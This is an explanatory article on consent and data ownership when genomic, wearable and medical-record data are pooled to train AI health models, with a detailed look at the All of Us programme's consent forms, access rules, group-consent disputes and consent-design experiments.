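# Consent and ownership when genomes, wearable data and medical records are pooled for AI

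## What is pooled, and what consent and ownership mean

Research programmes, companies and governments now combine each person's DNA sequence, wearable device readings and medical records. They train AI models on the pooled data, mostly to predict who will fall ill or to find the genes behind a disease. The people whose data are pooled have usually agreed to something, such as a research study, a genetic test, an app's terms or medical treatment. Consent concerns what they agreed to and whether they could have understood the later uses. Ownership concerns who may use, sell, share or delete the data, and who holds the resulting predictions and models.

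### What each kind of data reveals

A genome hardly changes between birth and death. Genomic data, meaning a person's DNA sequence or the list of places where it differs from a reference sequence, stay valid for life, and nobody can replace a leaked genome the way a bank replaces a card number. Relatives share it too. A child has half of each parent's DNA, and full siblings have about half in common, so a person who enrols in a study hands over partial information about people who never saw the consent form. For most common diseases no single gene settles much. Researchers instead add up the small effects of many variants into a polygenic risk score:

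score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Each x is the number of copies of a variant the person carries (0, 1 or 2), and each β is that variant's effect as estimated in earlier studies, usually of other people.

Wearable data are the continuous readings of a watch, ring, patch or glucose sensor. *11 million days of longitudinal wearable data reveal novel future health insights* (Fulda, Waxse and colleagues, 2026) uses readings as detailed as steps per minute from 29,351 Americans who wore a Fitbit, a wrist tracker. One day's step count was statistically linked to 231 diagnoses that people already had and 17 that they received later. A year's average was linked to 373 and 37. These links are patterns across thousands of people, and the year's average shows more of them partly because it is less noisy. Still, someone who shares a year of tracker data gives away more than someone who shares a day, even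 if both agreed to the same wording.

Wearable readings can also reveal things the wearer doesn't think of as being measured. The Apple study *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on 2.5 billion hours of Apple Watch and iPhone data from about 162,000 volunteers. The model detected pregnancy from hourly figures such as steps, walking speed and heart rate, with an AUROC of 0.864. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.) An older model that used only the watch's optical pulse signal reached 0.873, and the two combined reached 0.921. The combination also helped identify people who took beta blockers, a heart medicine.

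Medical records supply the outcomes that a model learns to predict. *Cross-biobank generalizability and accuracy of electronic health record-based predictors* describes them as containing diagnoses, laboratory values, free text and some social and economic information. The records are noisy, because a diagnosis carries the date a clinician entered it, which may be months after the symptoms began, and some illness never reaches a clinic. Fulda and colleagues counted someone as having a disease only if its code appeared on two separate dates. A model trained on such records learns to predict what doctors write down, which closely but not exactly matches who is ill.

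### How a model joins them

A multimodal model is an AI model trained on several kinds of data about the same people. The simplest way to build one is to put all of each person's data in one row of a table. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Clinic*, did this with Fitbit data and medical records from All of Us, a US government research programme with more than 870,000 participants. They marked each medical code as a one if it appeared in a person's record before a cut-off date and a zero if it did not, which gave over 10,000 columns. From 180 days of Fitbit data they computed 221 numbers per person, including averages, spreads, extremes and trends. They kept the more informative half of the Fitbit columns and joined them to an equal number from the records. They then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the column weights that best separated people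 who later developed a disease from people who did not.

Wang and colleagues also tried versions in which neural networks summarised the data. Across ten conditions, adding the Fitbit data raised AUROC by 8.9% on average, with gains ranging from 2% for heart failure to 12.2% for type 2 diabetes. The comparison slightly favours the joined models, because the researchers set the best of six ways of joining against the best of only two records-only models. The direction of the effect is still hard to doubt, because nearly every joined model beat its records-only counterpart.

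Other methods combine the sources before summarising them, so that the model can find what they have in common. *Unlocking rich genetic insights through multimodal AI with M-REGLE* (Zhou and Hormozdiari, 2025) describes one such method from Google. It feeds several heart signals, such as one lead of an electrocardiogram and the optical pulse signal common in smartwatches, into a neural network. The network compresses them into a short list of numbers describing the person's heart, then tries to rebuild the original waveforms from that list. The researchers then test each number for links to individual genetic variants and combine the results. *Applying multimodal AI to physiological waveforms improves genetic prediction of cardiovascular traits* (Zhou, Khasentino and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method found 13.0% more regions of the genome linked to the heart than treating each signal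 separately when it used that pair of signals, and 19.3% more when it used a full twelve-lead electrocardiogram. Most of the regions matched ones that earlier studies had reported, which supports the method but also means there were fewer new discoveries than the percentages suggest.

Zhang, Folarin and colleagues (2026) combined all three kinds of data in *Longitudinal wearable monitoring and polygenic risk for incident major depressive disorder*. They followed 3,030 All of Us volunteers with no depression diagnosis on record, 284 of whom later received one. They measured predictive accuracy with the C-index, which extends AUROC to events over time. It is the probability that, of two people, the one diagnosed earlier had the higher predicted risk.

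| Information in the model | C-index | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, body mass index, education, smoking, alcohol | 0.637 | |
| + polygenic risk score for depression | 0.650 | 0.013 |
| + first 180 days of Fitbit data | 0.679 | 0.029 |
| + later Fitbit data, month by month | 0.703 | 0.024 |
| + combinations of genetic score and behaviour | 0.705 | 0.002 |

The last row matters most for consent, small as it is. In simplified form, with G for the genetic score and S for how much a person's sleep varies from night to night, the model behind it looks like this:

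log(risk) = baseline + aG + bS + c(G × S)

The final term lets the same sleep pattern count differently in different people. Zhang and colleagues compared fairly irregular sleepers, whose nights varied by about 1.6 hours, with steadier ones, whose nights varied by 0.9 hours. The irregular sleepers' risk was 18% higher among people with a low genetic score, which could have been chance, and 42% higher among people with a high score, which probably was not. The evidence is limited because the study used conventional survival regression and everyone in the analysis had European ancestry. Its methods also describe no test of the finished model on a separate group, so some of the gain may be overfitting.

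No sequencing laboratory, clinic or wearable company such as Fitbit could compute the product G × S from its own file. Someone has to join the three files first, and the same is true of any estimate of a volunteer's future depression that relies on G × S. The volunteers had agreed to research use of their data when they enrolled, and Zhang and colleagues needed no further ethics approval because the data were de-identified (stripped of names and other direct identifiers). Nobody asked the volunteers about this particular prediction. One reply, which is fair as long as the estimates stay inside research, is that they joined a research programme so that scientists could make such findings, and that no insurer or employer received information about anyone from the study. The disagreement is over whether consent to the use of each dataset also covers whatever can be inferred by combining them.

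### What counts as consent

Informed consent has four elements. Researchers disclose what they will do, the person understands it, the person decides freely, and the person gives permission. US research rules set requirements for parts of this process. Their older wording, reproduced in Columbia University's *General requirements for informed consent (45 CFR 46.116)*, requires researchers to give people enough time to consider, seek consent in circumstances that minimise coercion or undue influence, and provide information in language people can understand. The first difficulty with pooled data is disclosure, because researchers cannot describe a model that nobody has yet thought of building. Several forms of consent have developed in response.

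| Form | What the person decides | Who decides on a later AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | Whether to join one described study | The person, whom researchers must ask again |
| Broad consent | Whether to allow a wide range of future research | An oversight body, project by project |
| Granular consent | Yes or no for each kind of data, recipient or purpose | The person, if the options foresaw the project |
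| Dynamic consent | Choices that they can revisit online over time | The person, if they read the notices |
| Opt-out | Whether to object | Whoever holds the data, unless the person objects |
| Waiver | Nothing | An ethics board, which excuses researchers from asking |

Programmes mix these forms of consent. Volunteers in Apple's study choose which types of data to share. So did the participants in *Association of genetic risk and physical activity with incident type 2 diabetes*, a second All of Us analysis of DNA, Fitbit data and medical records, which included only people who had agreed to share all three. This consent is granular, but only by type of data. Someone who ticks the boxes for all three types has no way to refuse their use in forecasting depression. A menu of purposes could allow that, but the form would be longer and the purposes would have to be guessed in advance. Dynamic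 consent removes the guessing but requires people's attention for years.

Ethics boards can waive consent only under certain conditions, chiefly that the research carries minimal risk, that researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver, and that the waiver does not harm the rights or welfare of the people concerned. Tracing every patient in a study of a million old records may well be impracticable. The US health department's advisory committee on research protections, SACHRP, found that boards struggled to decide when a full waiver was justified. It also complained that the rules on waivers led many boards to insist on consent forms padded with statements of little or no value, which arguably made the consent worse.

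### Owning data, controlling them, and deriving new ones

An owner, in the everyday sense, can keep others out, sell the thing, give it away or destroy it. Lawyers disagree about whether facts about a body can be property in this sense, and in practice most disputes are about who controls the data. The data custodian is the organisation that holds the data and decides who may use them. It usually uses controlled access, releasing data only to approved users for approved purposes under a signed agreement. To see the data behind the depression study, for example, a researcher must register with All of Us, complete ethics training and accept a data use agreement. Zhang and colleagues analysed the data inside the programme's own computing system but did not own them. The volunteers did not run the programme, but they had a say because they can usually withdraw.

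Raw data are the DNA sequence, the heart readings or the laboratory result. Derived data are anything computed from them, including risk scores, numerical summaries, synthetic records and trained models. In Google's heart method, researchers turned waveforms into a signature, used the signature to identify regions of the genome, and used those regions to build a risk score for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. They then applied the score to people in other studies in Indiana and Britain. By that stage no row of data belonged to an original participant, although the score would not exist without them. Derivation also limits the effect of withdrawal. If a custodian deletes someone's file, the weights of a model already trained on it (the numbers learned in training that together make up the model) do not change until a developer retrains the model.

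Some technical safeguards rely on this split. *Artificial Intelligence and Genomic Data Analysis* (Blaga, Mihuț and colleagues, 2026) describes federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model by exchanging only its parameters, so patient data never leaves the building. This protects the raw data, but an agreement that covers only patient records doesn't cover the parameters the hospitals share. Consent forms can cover more than the records. Erturk and colleagues, for example, withheld their model weights and code because of the terms of their participants' consent.

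### The legal baseline in the United States and Europe

The Common Rule governs research on people that US federal agencies conduct or support, so it often does not cover research that a company funds itself. Under the rule's definition, which the Social Security Administration publishes among its own rules, a human subject is a living person from whom researchers obtain information directly, or about whom they obtain, use, analyse or generate identifiable private information. Work on data that are not identifiable therefore needs no consent under the rule. Coded data count as not identifiable if the investigators cannot link the codes to people, according to *FAQs from Applicants*, an archived page of the US National Institutes of Health. Where data are identifiable, the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for informed consent* (2019) lets researchers ask for broad consent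 instead of specific consent, but only to store, maintain and reuse data and samples. They must then describe the types of research in general terms, according to the text in Bradley University's *General Requirements of Informed Consent*. Unless they plan to send people details of each study, they must also warn them that they will not hear about particular studies and might have refused some of them. Federal agencies must re-examine what "identifiable" means at least every four years and list any technology that makes data identifiable, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020).

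HIPAA, the US health privacy law of 1996, binds health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and their contractors, but does not cover many health apps. Its privacy rule protects information only while that information is identifiable. *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services, describes two methods of de-identification. In expert determination, a qualified specialist concludes that the risk of anyone identifying a person is very small. In safe harbor, the holder removes 18 listed identifiers and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. UC Davis Health reproduces most of the list, which includes telephone numbers, device serial numbers, and finger and voice prints, and ends with any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The list does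 not name DNA, and whether a whole genome falls under that last item is debatable. Safe harbor also requires removing dates more exact than the year, which makes it awkward for daily wearable data. Once data are de-identified by either method, the privacy rule no longer protects them, as TechTarget's *De-Identification of PHI According to the HIPAA Privacy Rule* notes, and a hospital may share or sell them without asking the patient. How well de-identification protects genomes has to be tested by experiment.

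The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires a legal ground for any handling of personal data. Article 9 also forbids the use of sensitive data, including health and genetic data, unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception. Others cover medical care, public health, and scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law and proper safeguards, so a European programme may lawfully pool records without asking each patient. Member states can add conditions for genetic and health data, so the rules vary by country. Replacing names with codes has less legal effect than in the United States, because coded data remain personal data for anyone with reasonable means of tracing them back to a person. Wearable readings count as health data when they reveal something about a person's health, and the pregnancy result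 suggests that this category is wider than users might expect.

These rules mostly govern how data move. A separate US law, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA), limits what others may do with genetic information once they have it. Health insurers may not use it to decide eligibility or set premiums, and employers may not use it in hiring, firing, pay or promotion. Genetic information covers a person's own genetic tests, relatives' tests and family medical history, according to *Genetic Discrimination*, a guide from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). Employers may request it for a voluntary wellness programme but may not reward employees for providing it.

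GINA has large gaps. It does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. It exempts employers with fewer than 15 staff, and the US military may use genetic information in employment decisions. Some states go further. California, for example, extended its own protection in 2011 to housing, mortgage lending and education. Pooling opens another gap, because GINA's definition of genetic information is based on genetic tests and family history, and a forecast made only from sleep data and clinic visits contains neither. Adding a polygenic score would bring the forecast closer to that definition, but any protection would apply only against the health insurers and employers that GINA binds. In a state without its own law on this, a life insurer that obtained the forecast could use it to set a premium, even if it included the polygenic score.

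## All of Us asks volunteers for all three kinds of data

All of Us, the US programme behind the depression study, asks each volunteer for DNA, wearable data and medical records. It began enrolling adults in May 2017 and aims to recruit at least a million people. On 30 June 2026 it released data on more than 747,000 participants to researchers, including over 535,000 whole genomes and nearly 482,000 medical records. NIH, which runs the programme, called it the world's largest database joining genomes to medical records (NIH, 2026).

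### How few people supply everything

NIH did not say how many people in the June release had shared Fitbit data. The best count comes from *The All of Us Research Program's wearables dataset* (Patten, Preble and colleagues, 2026), which used the previous release, version 8. In that release, 59,018 people had shared Fitbit data. About 27,000 of them (46%) had also supplied a medical record, a genome, physical measurements and survey answers. Of those, 25,877 had also answered a further survey on social circumstances.

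| | Version 8 (February 2025) | Version 9 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 633,000 | 747,000 |
| Whole genomes | 414,000 | 535,000 |
| Medical records | 393,000 | 482,000 |
| Fitbit data | 59,000 | not announced |
| All of these, plus surveys and measurements | about 27,000 | not announced |

The version 8 totals come from AIM-AHEAD, an NIH-funded programme that trains researchers in health AI. They imply that about 4% of the people in the database supplied everything. Dividing the same 27,000 by the 747,000 people in version 9 would give 3.6%, but that figure isn't reliable because the 27,000 excludes anyone who completed their set after version 8.

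About 34,000 volunteers in the wearables dataset linked a Fitbit they already owned, and about 25,000 joined a study that gave them one free from 2021 onwards. The free devices changed who took part. Among people with enough activity data to analyse, those given a Fitbit were poorer than those who had their own, and 55% of them were white, compared with 77% of the owners. Even so, Patten and colleagues describe the people in the All of Us dataset as older, more often female and better educated than the US population. A model that needs all three kinds of data is therefore trained on a small and unusual part of a very large database.

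### The agreements, step by step

According to the All of Us Research Program's *What Participants Share*, a volunteer creates an account, watches a series of videos and signs electronically, at home or at a partner centre. *Implementing a universal informed consent process for the All of Us Research* (Doerr, Grayson and colleagues, 2019) describes an agreement split into separate modules. Each module has icons, short videos and brief text, followed by a few quiz questions and a form to sign. The quiz is mainly meant to teach, and its questions target common misunderstandings, such as the belief that joining a study is a kind of medical treatment.

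| Agreement | What it permits | What happens if the person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Surveys and data from outside sources; also measurements, samples, DNA analysis and wearables if the programme invites them | The person cannot take part |
| Medical records | Regular collection of all available records | The person can take part, but the programme may not ask for samples |
| DNA results | Telling the person about medically important findings | The person does not receive those findings |
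| Linking a device | Use of Fitbit data, including past data | The person can still take part |

The agreement about DNA results, which is easy to misread, covers what the programme tells volunteers. Permission for researchers to study their DNA is part of the agreement to join, so someone who wants to join but objects to genetic research has to refuse to give samples. Before agreeing to receive results, volunteers can see a list of the conditions covered, but there is no comparable list of the research that scientists may do with their genomes.

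Volunteers can share all of their medical records or none, so they cannot share a heart clinic's notes and withhold a psychiatrist's. Doerr and colleagues explain that a doctor treating one condition may mention another in free text, so the programme could not guarantee that it had removed everything a person wanted withheld. Promising a choice it couldn't deliver would arguably have been worse. But the records can include HIV status, mental illness and treatment for drug use. Someone who refuses to share them may never get the chance to contribute a genome, so the separate signatures offer less choice than they seem to.

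Volunteers who link a Fitbit can also donate everything the company has stored about them, including data from before they joined. The oldest readings in the dataset date from October 2009, more than seven years before the programme opened, and nobody collected them for research. Fitbit's algorithms process the data before the programme receives it, so researchers see step counts and sleep records but not the raw movement signal.

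### What the joining form discloses

In the form it used from April 2020, the All of Us Research Program (2020) tells volunteers that approved researchers may come from anywhere in the world and that "Their research may be on nearly any topic." These researchers may also "work for commercial companies, like drug companies", and NIH has since invited commercial organisations to register for access. In a separate privacy fact sheet, the programme promises not to sell the data to anyone, though drug companies may use them.

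The form does not mention AI when it describes the research or its risks. The closest passage is a warning that "some of the methods we will use may not even be invented yet". That wording is probably broad enough legally to cover a model that forecasts depression, but it does little to help a reader imagine one. The form describes researchers looking for patterns that affect people's health, and someone could sincerely agree to that without expecting a computer to estimate their own future risk from their sleep.

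The form explains the dangers of pooling better. It says the main risk is to privacy, and that a breach could do more harm because the programme holds so many types of data about each volunteer. Someone might identify volunteers even without their names, though the programme describes the chance as "very small, but it is not zero". The form also warns that health privacy rules such as HIPAA may stop protecting information once the programme has it. The passage on genetic discrimination is less complete, because it mentions GINA's exemption for small employers but not the kinds of insurance the law doesn't cover.

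Volunteers who give measurements and samples receive a single payment of $25. They are told "you will not get any profits" if research on their data leads to a product, and the inventions belong to the researchers who develop them. In return, the programme offers volunteers information, and by June 2026 it had delivered more than 733,000 DNA results to over 277,000 people. More than 5,490 people learned of a variant that Denny describes as potentially life-saving to know about (*Advancing Cross-NIH Science Through Shared Genomic and Real-World Data Infrastructure*, 2026). For those people, this information was worth more than $25, but most volunteers received nothing comparable.

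Volunteers can withdraw at any time. The programme then destroys their samples and stops using their data for new studies, but it cannot recover data or samples that researchers already have. It keeps their names and contact details, and will supply the old data again if someone needs to check a past result. The passage on withdrawal does not mention trained models, so volunteers who leave have no promise about models that earlier studies produced.

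### Whether volunteers understood

*Assessment of the All of Us research program's informed consent process* (Doerr, Moore and colleagues, 2020) analysed the quiz answers of nearly 250,000 participants. More than 95% answered correctly that the programme is not medical care, that taking part is voluntary, and that they could withdraw. They were less sure about the risk to privacy.

The sample is very large, and the results are good on the points covered. But those points would apply to almost any study, and people did worst on privacy, the main risk the programme names. People answered just after seeing the explanation, so the scores measure what they took in that day and are weak evidence of what they would remember years later, when someone proposed a new use of their data. None of the reported questions tested whether participants expected companies to use their data or understood what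 someone could infer from the combined data.

In a much smaller study, researchers worked with four community health centres to interview 18 people with very limited reading skills, half individually and half in focus groups. According to *Study Sheds Light on Improving Informed Consent Readability* (2019), some of them struggled to tell research from medical care, a distinction that nearly everyone in the quiz got right. Several common research terms meant nothing to them. Doerr and colleagues add that these readers understood some words differently from the people who wrote the materials. Many relied on relatives to explain things, so isolated people were worse off. They also asked sensible questions, including who would see their information and why the researchers needed their blood, DNA and records.

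Eighteen interviews are too few to show how common these difficulties are, but they suggest that the quiz scores overstate how well the process works, because people who can't get through an online form are less likely to be among the participants whose answers researchers analyse. The problem is probably milder among Fitbit users, since 63% of those with enough activity data have a college degree. That figure reflects who takes part, though, and the programme has set out to recruit people with less education.

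### What replaces asking again

Researchers need neither further consent from volunteers nor approval from the programme's ethics board for each new study, because the board classes research on the released data as not involving human subjects.

Access is quick as a result. Denny, the programme's chief executive, estimates that researchers start work less than two hours after first visiting the website, compared with 9 to 12 months to get access to other large cohorts. Unlike the usual oversight body under broad consent, All of Us mostly approves the researcher and checks projects afterwards. But under the joining form, the programme must approve what a researcher wants to do with physical samples.

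Four tiers of access limit what each user sees, as the All of Us Research Program's *All of Us Agreements and Policy Glossary* sets out:

| Tier | Contents | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Totals and summary statistics | Anyone |
| Registered | Individual medical records, wearable data, surveys and measurements, with details blurred | Approved researchers |
| Controlled | More exact individual data, and genomes | Researchers approved for this tier |
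| Controlled Plus | More sensitive and detailed data for specialised projects | Researchers who make a further application |

In the registered tier, the programme shifts each person's dates back by a random 1 to 365 days and removes free text and most locations smaller than a state. Genomes are available only in the controlled tier and above, where the programme obscures individual data much less. A researcher combining all three kinds of data therefore has to use records that reveal more about each person.

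Every project must have a description in a public directory, where anyone can ask for a review. Requests go to the Resource Access Board, whose members include participants and specialists in bioethics, privacy and clinical research. The board also audits projects on its own initiative. It can ask researchers to change or pause their work, and for serious violations it can recommend ending the project or closing the researcher's account, according to the All of Us Research Program's *Policy Questions*.

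The board also grants exceptions. Researchers normally may not publish a count of fewer than 20 people, because people in very small groups are easier to identify. The board retroactively allowed *Association of step counts over time with the risk of chronic disease* to report exact counts below 20 because it judged the risk to privacy very low. Participants had no say in that decision, though it may well have been right.

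Public project descriptions give participants a power that most medical databases don't offer, but that power depends on somebody reading the directory, and nearly 23,000 researchers have used the data. Review can also come too late. A board that reviews projects after they start can stop further analysis, but it cannot recall a published paper that stigmatises a group. Researchers must tell the programme about a publication at least two weeks in advance, but they do not need its approval.

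The All of Us Research Program's *Code of Conduct* (2026), updated in July, bars researchers from trying to identify participants or their relatives, and from generating anything, such as a facial image, that could help someone do so. They may use the data only for health research and never for marketing. They may not copy individual data, or synthetic data made from real participants' data, out of the programme's computing system. The programme logs their work. If they break the code, it can close their accounts, publish their names and seek financial or legal penalties.

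The code also bans any AI tool that "could result in the export of participant-level data". A researcher can install and run a model inside the system, but cannot send participants' medical histories to an outside service such as ChatGPT, even if the service promises not to keep them. Researchers can export summary statistics if no count is below 20. They cannot currently export models trained on individual data, although the programme claims no intellectual property in products developed from its data.

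Researchers also need permission to link a participant's data to individual data from elsewhere. This rule guards against someone matching a de-identified record to a commercial database, for example. It doesn't apply to the combination of data that made the depression forecasts possible, because the programme has already joined each volunteer's genome, Fitbit data and medical record. The code protects participants well against careless or dishonest researchers. It doesn't address whether they would have wanted a particular lawful and careful study, a question the programme settled when they joined.

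### When one person's consent affects a group

A volunteer's decision can help relatives as well as harm them. Denny describes a man in his sixties who learned from the programme that he carried a variant linked to thyroid cancer. Doctors found an early tumour and removed his thyroid. They then found the same variant in his sibling, who is now under observation. Findings about a whole people can be less welcome. The best-known American dispute over such findings involved the Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people whose home is in the Grand Canyon.

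In 1990 researchers at Arizona State University began collecting blood from members of the Havasupai tribe, about 200 of whom eventually gave samples. The tribe had very high rates of diabetes, and many members understood the research to be about diabetes, but the written consent form covered behavioural and medical disorders in general. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migration of the tribe's ancestors. The migration research was especially painful because it placed the tribe's origins in Asia, while Havasupai tradition places them in the Grand Canyon.

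Carletta Tilousi, a tribal member, learned of the other studies in 2003 when she attended a student's doctoral presentation at the university. The tribe and some of its members sued. In 2010 the university's governing board settled, paying $700,000 to 41 members and returning the remaining blood samples. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the original consent had covered the later work.

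All of Us warns its volunteers much more frankly than the Havasupai were warned. It tells them that research may be on nearly any topic, and that others could use the results to support harmful ideas about racial or ethnic groups. This addresses one part of the Havasupai complaint, that researchers did work people hadn't expected. But a franker warning doesn't protect members of the same group who never gave blood, since samples from two hundred Havasupai were enough to support claims about all 650.

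NIH began formal consultation with tribal nations in 2019, after enrolment in All of Us had started, and tribal leaders objected to this order. During the consultation, the programme did not give researchers the data of people who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. It also committed to seeking a tribal nation's agreement before recruiting on that nation's land. Tribal members could still join as individuals elsewhere. Researchers can now use data from volunteers who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native, and the code of conduct requires them to follow the programme's policies on respectful research with Indigenous people and any tribal laws that apply.

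Indigenous groups have asked for more than consultation. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published the CARE principles, which are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Authority to control is the most demanding because it gives Indigenous peoples a right to govern data about them, including data that outside institutions hold. The principles were a response to an open-data movement that concentrated on making datasets easy to find and reuse. All of Us fits that movement closely, since access is free and researchers can start within two hours.

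The argument for group permission is that when a study can damage a group's reputation, its legal claims or its account of its own history, every member bears the risk, and a few volunteers have no standing to accept it for the rest. Tribal nations have a further argument because they are governments. Many already review research on their land, much as a state regulates what happens within its borders, and a national database that recruits their citizens individually bypasses that review.

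Critics reply that a group veto can override the people it is supposed to protect. A tribal member who wants to contribute to diabetes research may not want a council to decide, and many members live far from tribal land. Most groups also have no one who could give permission. People with schizophrenia and Black Americans, for example, have no government to do so, although research can stigmatise both groups. Exclusion also carries medical risks. Only 192 of the 54,509 people with enough Fitbit activity data in version 8, about 0.4%, were in the American Indian or Alaska Native category, though the 5,451 people grouped under multiple populations may include others. A model trained on so few people could be wrong about them without anyone noticing.

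These objections defeat a general rule that every affected group must agree. They are much weaker against requiring permission from tribal nations, which have recognised governments and their own procedures for giving or refusing it. A nation's permission can be required in addition to each person's consent, so that nobody has to take part because a council said yes. The hard case is a member who joins alone in a distant city. Giving the nation control over all of that person's data seems too much, but a project that sets out to study the nation itself is different, because it concerns every member, not just the volunteers. Pooled AI research makes this distinction harder to draw, because a model can pick up patterns tied to a particular ancestry even when its developers never set out to study a people. In that case, it may never occur to anyone to ask for the nation's permission.

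### Long promises and a shrinking budget

In a mission statement presented to researchers, the All of Us Research Program refers to "partnerships for decades". Its joining form commits the programme to at least ten years, although Congress funds it year by year. The form sets no limit on how long the programme may keep data and samples. "The data I contribute today will outlive me", one participant, a physician, said after a programme event in April 2026.

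All of Us received $541 million in the 2023 financial year and $357 million in 2024, a cut of 34%. Friends of All of Us, a coalition campaigning for the programme's funding, warned then that enrolment and data collection would slow. By 2026 the budget had fallen to roughly $150 million, 72% below its 2023 level. The Next Web's *NIH unveils the world’s largest genomics-and-health database* (2026) points out that a major source of the money, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, expires at the end of the 2026 financial year. More than 50 medical organisations have written to Congress about the funding. In a June letter published by the American Association on Health and Disability, or AAHD (2026), the signatories feared that $113.8 million from the NIH director's budget would cover little beyond data security and the upkeep of existing data and samples.

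The signatories want more money, so they have reason to describe the danger strongly. Their order of priorities is still believable, because a programme short of funds would protect its database first. They expect new enrolment, new data and contact with participants to suffer, among other things. The programme's plans already show some strain. It hoped to enrol a million people and have all their baseline data by the end of 2026, but in June it had enrolled about 883,000, many with incomplete data. Denny lists any repeat collection of measurements and samples as "Funds Permitting".

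Contact matters for consent because the right to withdraw is of little use to people who have forgotten that they joined. One of the programme's goals for 2026 is to have more than 300,000 actively engaged participants, about a third of those enrolled. Medical records and Fitbit readings can keep arriving without the volunteer doing anything. Nancy Kass, the bioethicist who chaired the programme's ethics board, told Healthcare Innovation that when a government does research on its own people "we may not get second chances". If cuts spared the database but ended the newsletters and surveys, researchers would keep getting more data about volunteers, who would hear less about how it is used.

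## Experiments on whether people understand and can steer later uses

Volunteers in All of Us consent to most later uses of their data when they join. Researchers elsewhere have tried consent forms that offer more choices, let people change their choices later, or rely on a chatbot for explanations. In August 2026, a team in Austria and Germany published a small test of a very detailed form.

Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention*, first asked five experts what a granular consent form needed. Their requests included visible expiry dates and warnings about the less obvious consequences of sharing. Seven people with heart disease, aged 55 to 74, then tried two versions on a smartphone mock-up. The single-step version put recipients and purposes together on one screen. The multi-step version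 used several screens and let people choose which data each recipient could have.

Both versions scored above 84 out of 100 for ease of use, and the researchers found no significant difference in effort, sense of control or willingness to share. With seven patients, the study could have detected only a very large difference. If anything, the patients felt more in control with the single-step form, which they rated 5.62 out of 7, against 4.86 for the multi-step one. Pakianathan and colleagues report that most patients preferred the multi-step version, but judging by the remarks they quote, that was at most four of the seven. Two chose the single-step form, and a third wanted something in between, saying of the longer one, "If there were even more, I'd start to panic".

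The interviews are more useful than the scores. Patients mostly judged requests by who was asking. They were comfortable sharing data with doctors and researchers, and one would have given clinical studies a general authorisation. They wanted finer control over what policymakers and insurers could see, and one said government agencies had no business knowing whether a patient weighed 80 or 120 kilos. Another wanted a separate tick box for each kind of data.

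Several patients assumed that AI was already in use once they shared anything. One said people probably don't know where AI is used, and another felt "powerless". Three wanted the form to address AI separately, either at the beginning or as a choice covering every recipient. A single AI box would still not distinguish between running an existing model on someone's heart readings and training a new model on them. All seven patients had tracked their own health for over a year and were willing to share, so they probably coped with the forms better than most patients would.

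### Sixty decisions

Suppose a form covers four kinds of data (genome, wearable readings, medical record and survey answers), five recipients (the person's doctor, a university, a charity, a company and a government agency) and three purposes (care, medical research and training AI). Full control then takes

4 × 5 × 3 = 60

yes-or-no decisions. At ten seconds each that is ten minutes, with no time to read an explanation, and every extra recipient adds twelve more. A form that asks about each list separately needs only 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 ticks. But someone who ticks "genome" in one list and "company" in another can no longer let the company have step counts alone.

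Designers have other ways to shorten the task, and each takes something from the person.

| Shortcut | How it works | What the person gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The form fills in all 60 answers and the person changes the exceptions | Anyone who changes nothing gets the designer's choices |
| Bundle | One answer covers all four kinds of data, which leaves 15 decisions | The person can't share step counts and withhold a genome |
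| Standing preference | A rule such as "yes to universities, ask me about companies" answers future requests | The rule may admit a study the person would have refused |

Pakianathan and colleagues suggest defaults based on how much a person trusts each recipient. This fits what their patients said, although trust in "researchers" is an imprecise guide when the researchers may work for a drug company.

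In an Australian screening project, the default set the consent terms for most participants. *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,212 people who took a genetic test to learn their chance of having a child with a severe inherited condition. The project offered everyone ten optional questions about later research. Only 23.5% answered any of them, and the rest stayed with the broad consent they had given on another page.

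Haas and colleagues accept that the three-quarters of people who stayed with broad consent may not have actively preferred it. Nearly everyone had to find the questions through an optional item on a dashboard, and 91% of the website users who made no choices never opened the page. Another 86 people, usually because of a technical fault, enrolled through a version that showed them the same optional questions along the way, and 87.2% of them answered. This group was small and was not randomly assigned, but the difference in response rates is far too large to be chance.

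Among people who answered, 78.2% would let universities use their samples and data, 59.2% would let governments and 33.7% would let commercial organisations. Only 31.1% said yes to all seven questions about organisations and types of research. Nobody knows how the other 14,000 or so would have answered, which matters a great deal to a company hoping to train a model on their genomes. Designers can't solve the problem with a neutral form, because the number of options offered influences what people choose, according to *Research participants’ perceptions and views on consent for biobank research*, a review of studies of people who had gone through the consent process.

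### Consent that people can revise

Dynamic consent postpones some of the decisions. Wallace and Miola (2021) point out in *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study* that the term can mean either the online interface or a general approach that involves participants more closely.

The CHRIS study in South Tyrol, northern Italy, has used such an interface since it began in 2011. In *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*, Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022) describe how residents receive a letter and brochure, visit the study centre, watch a film, talk to an assistant and fill in a form on a screen. Participants must agree to some items, including blood samples and the building of family trees, but they can choose whether to share coded data with research partners or through scientific databases, what should happen to their data after death, and which personal results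 they want to hear about. They can change these choices later online or by telephone, and the study sends them newsletters in German or Italian.

CHRIS in effect uses broad consent with adjustable settings. Participants agree to research in areas fixed in advance, such as heart disease and cancer. The study keeps them informed as the work develops but does not ask permission for each new analysis.

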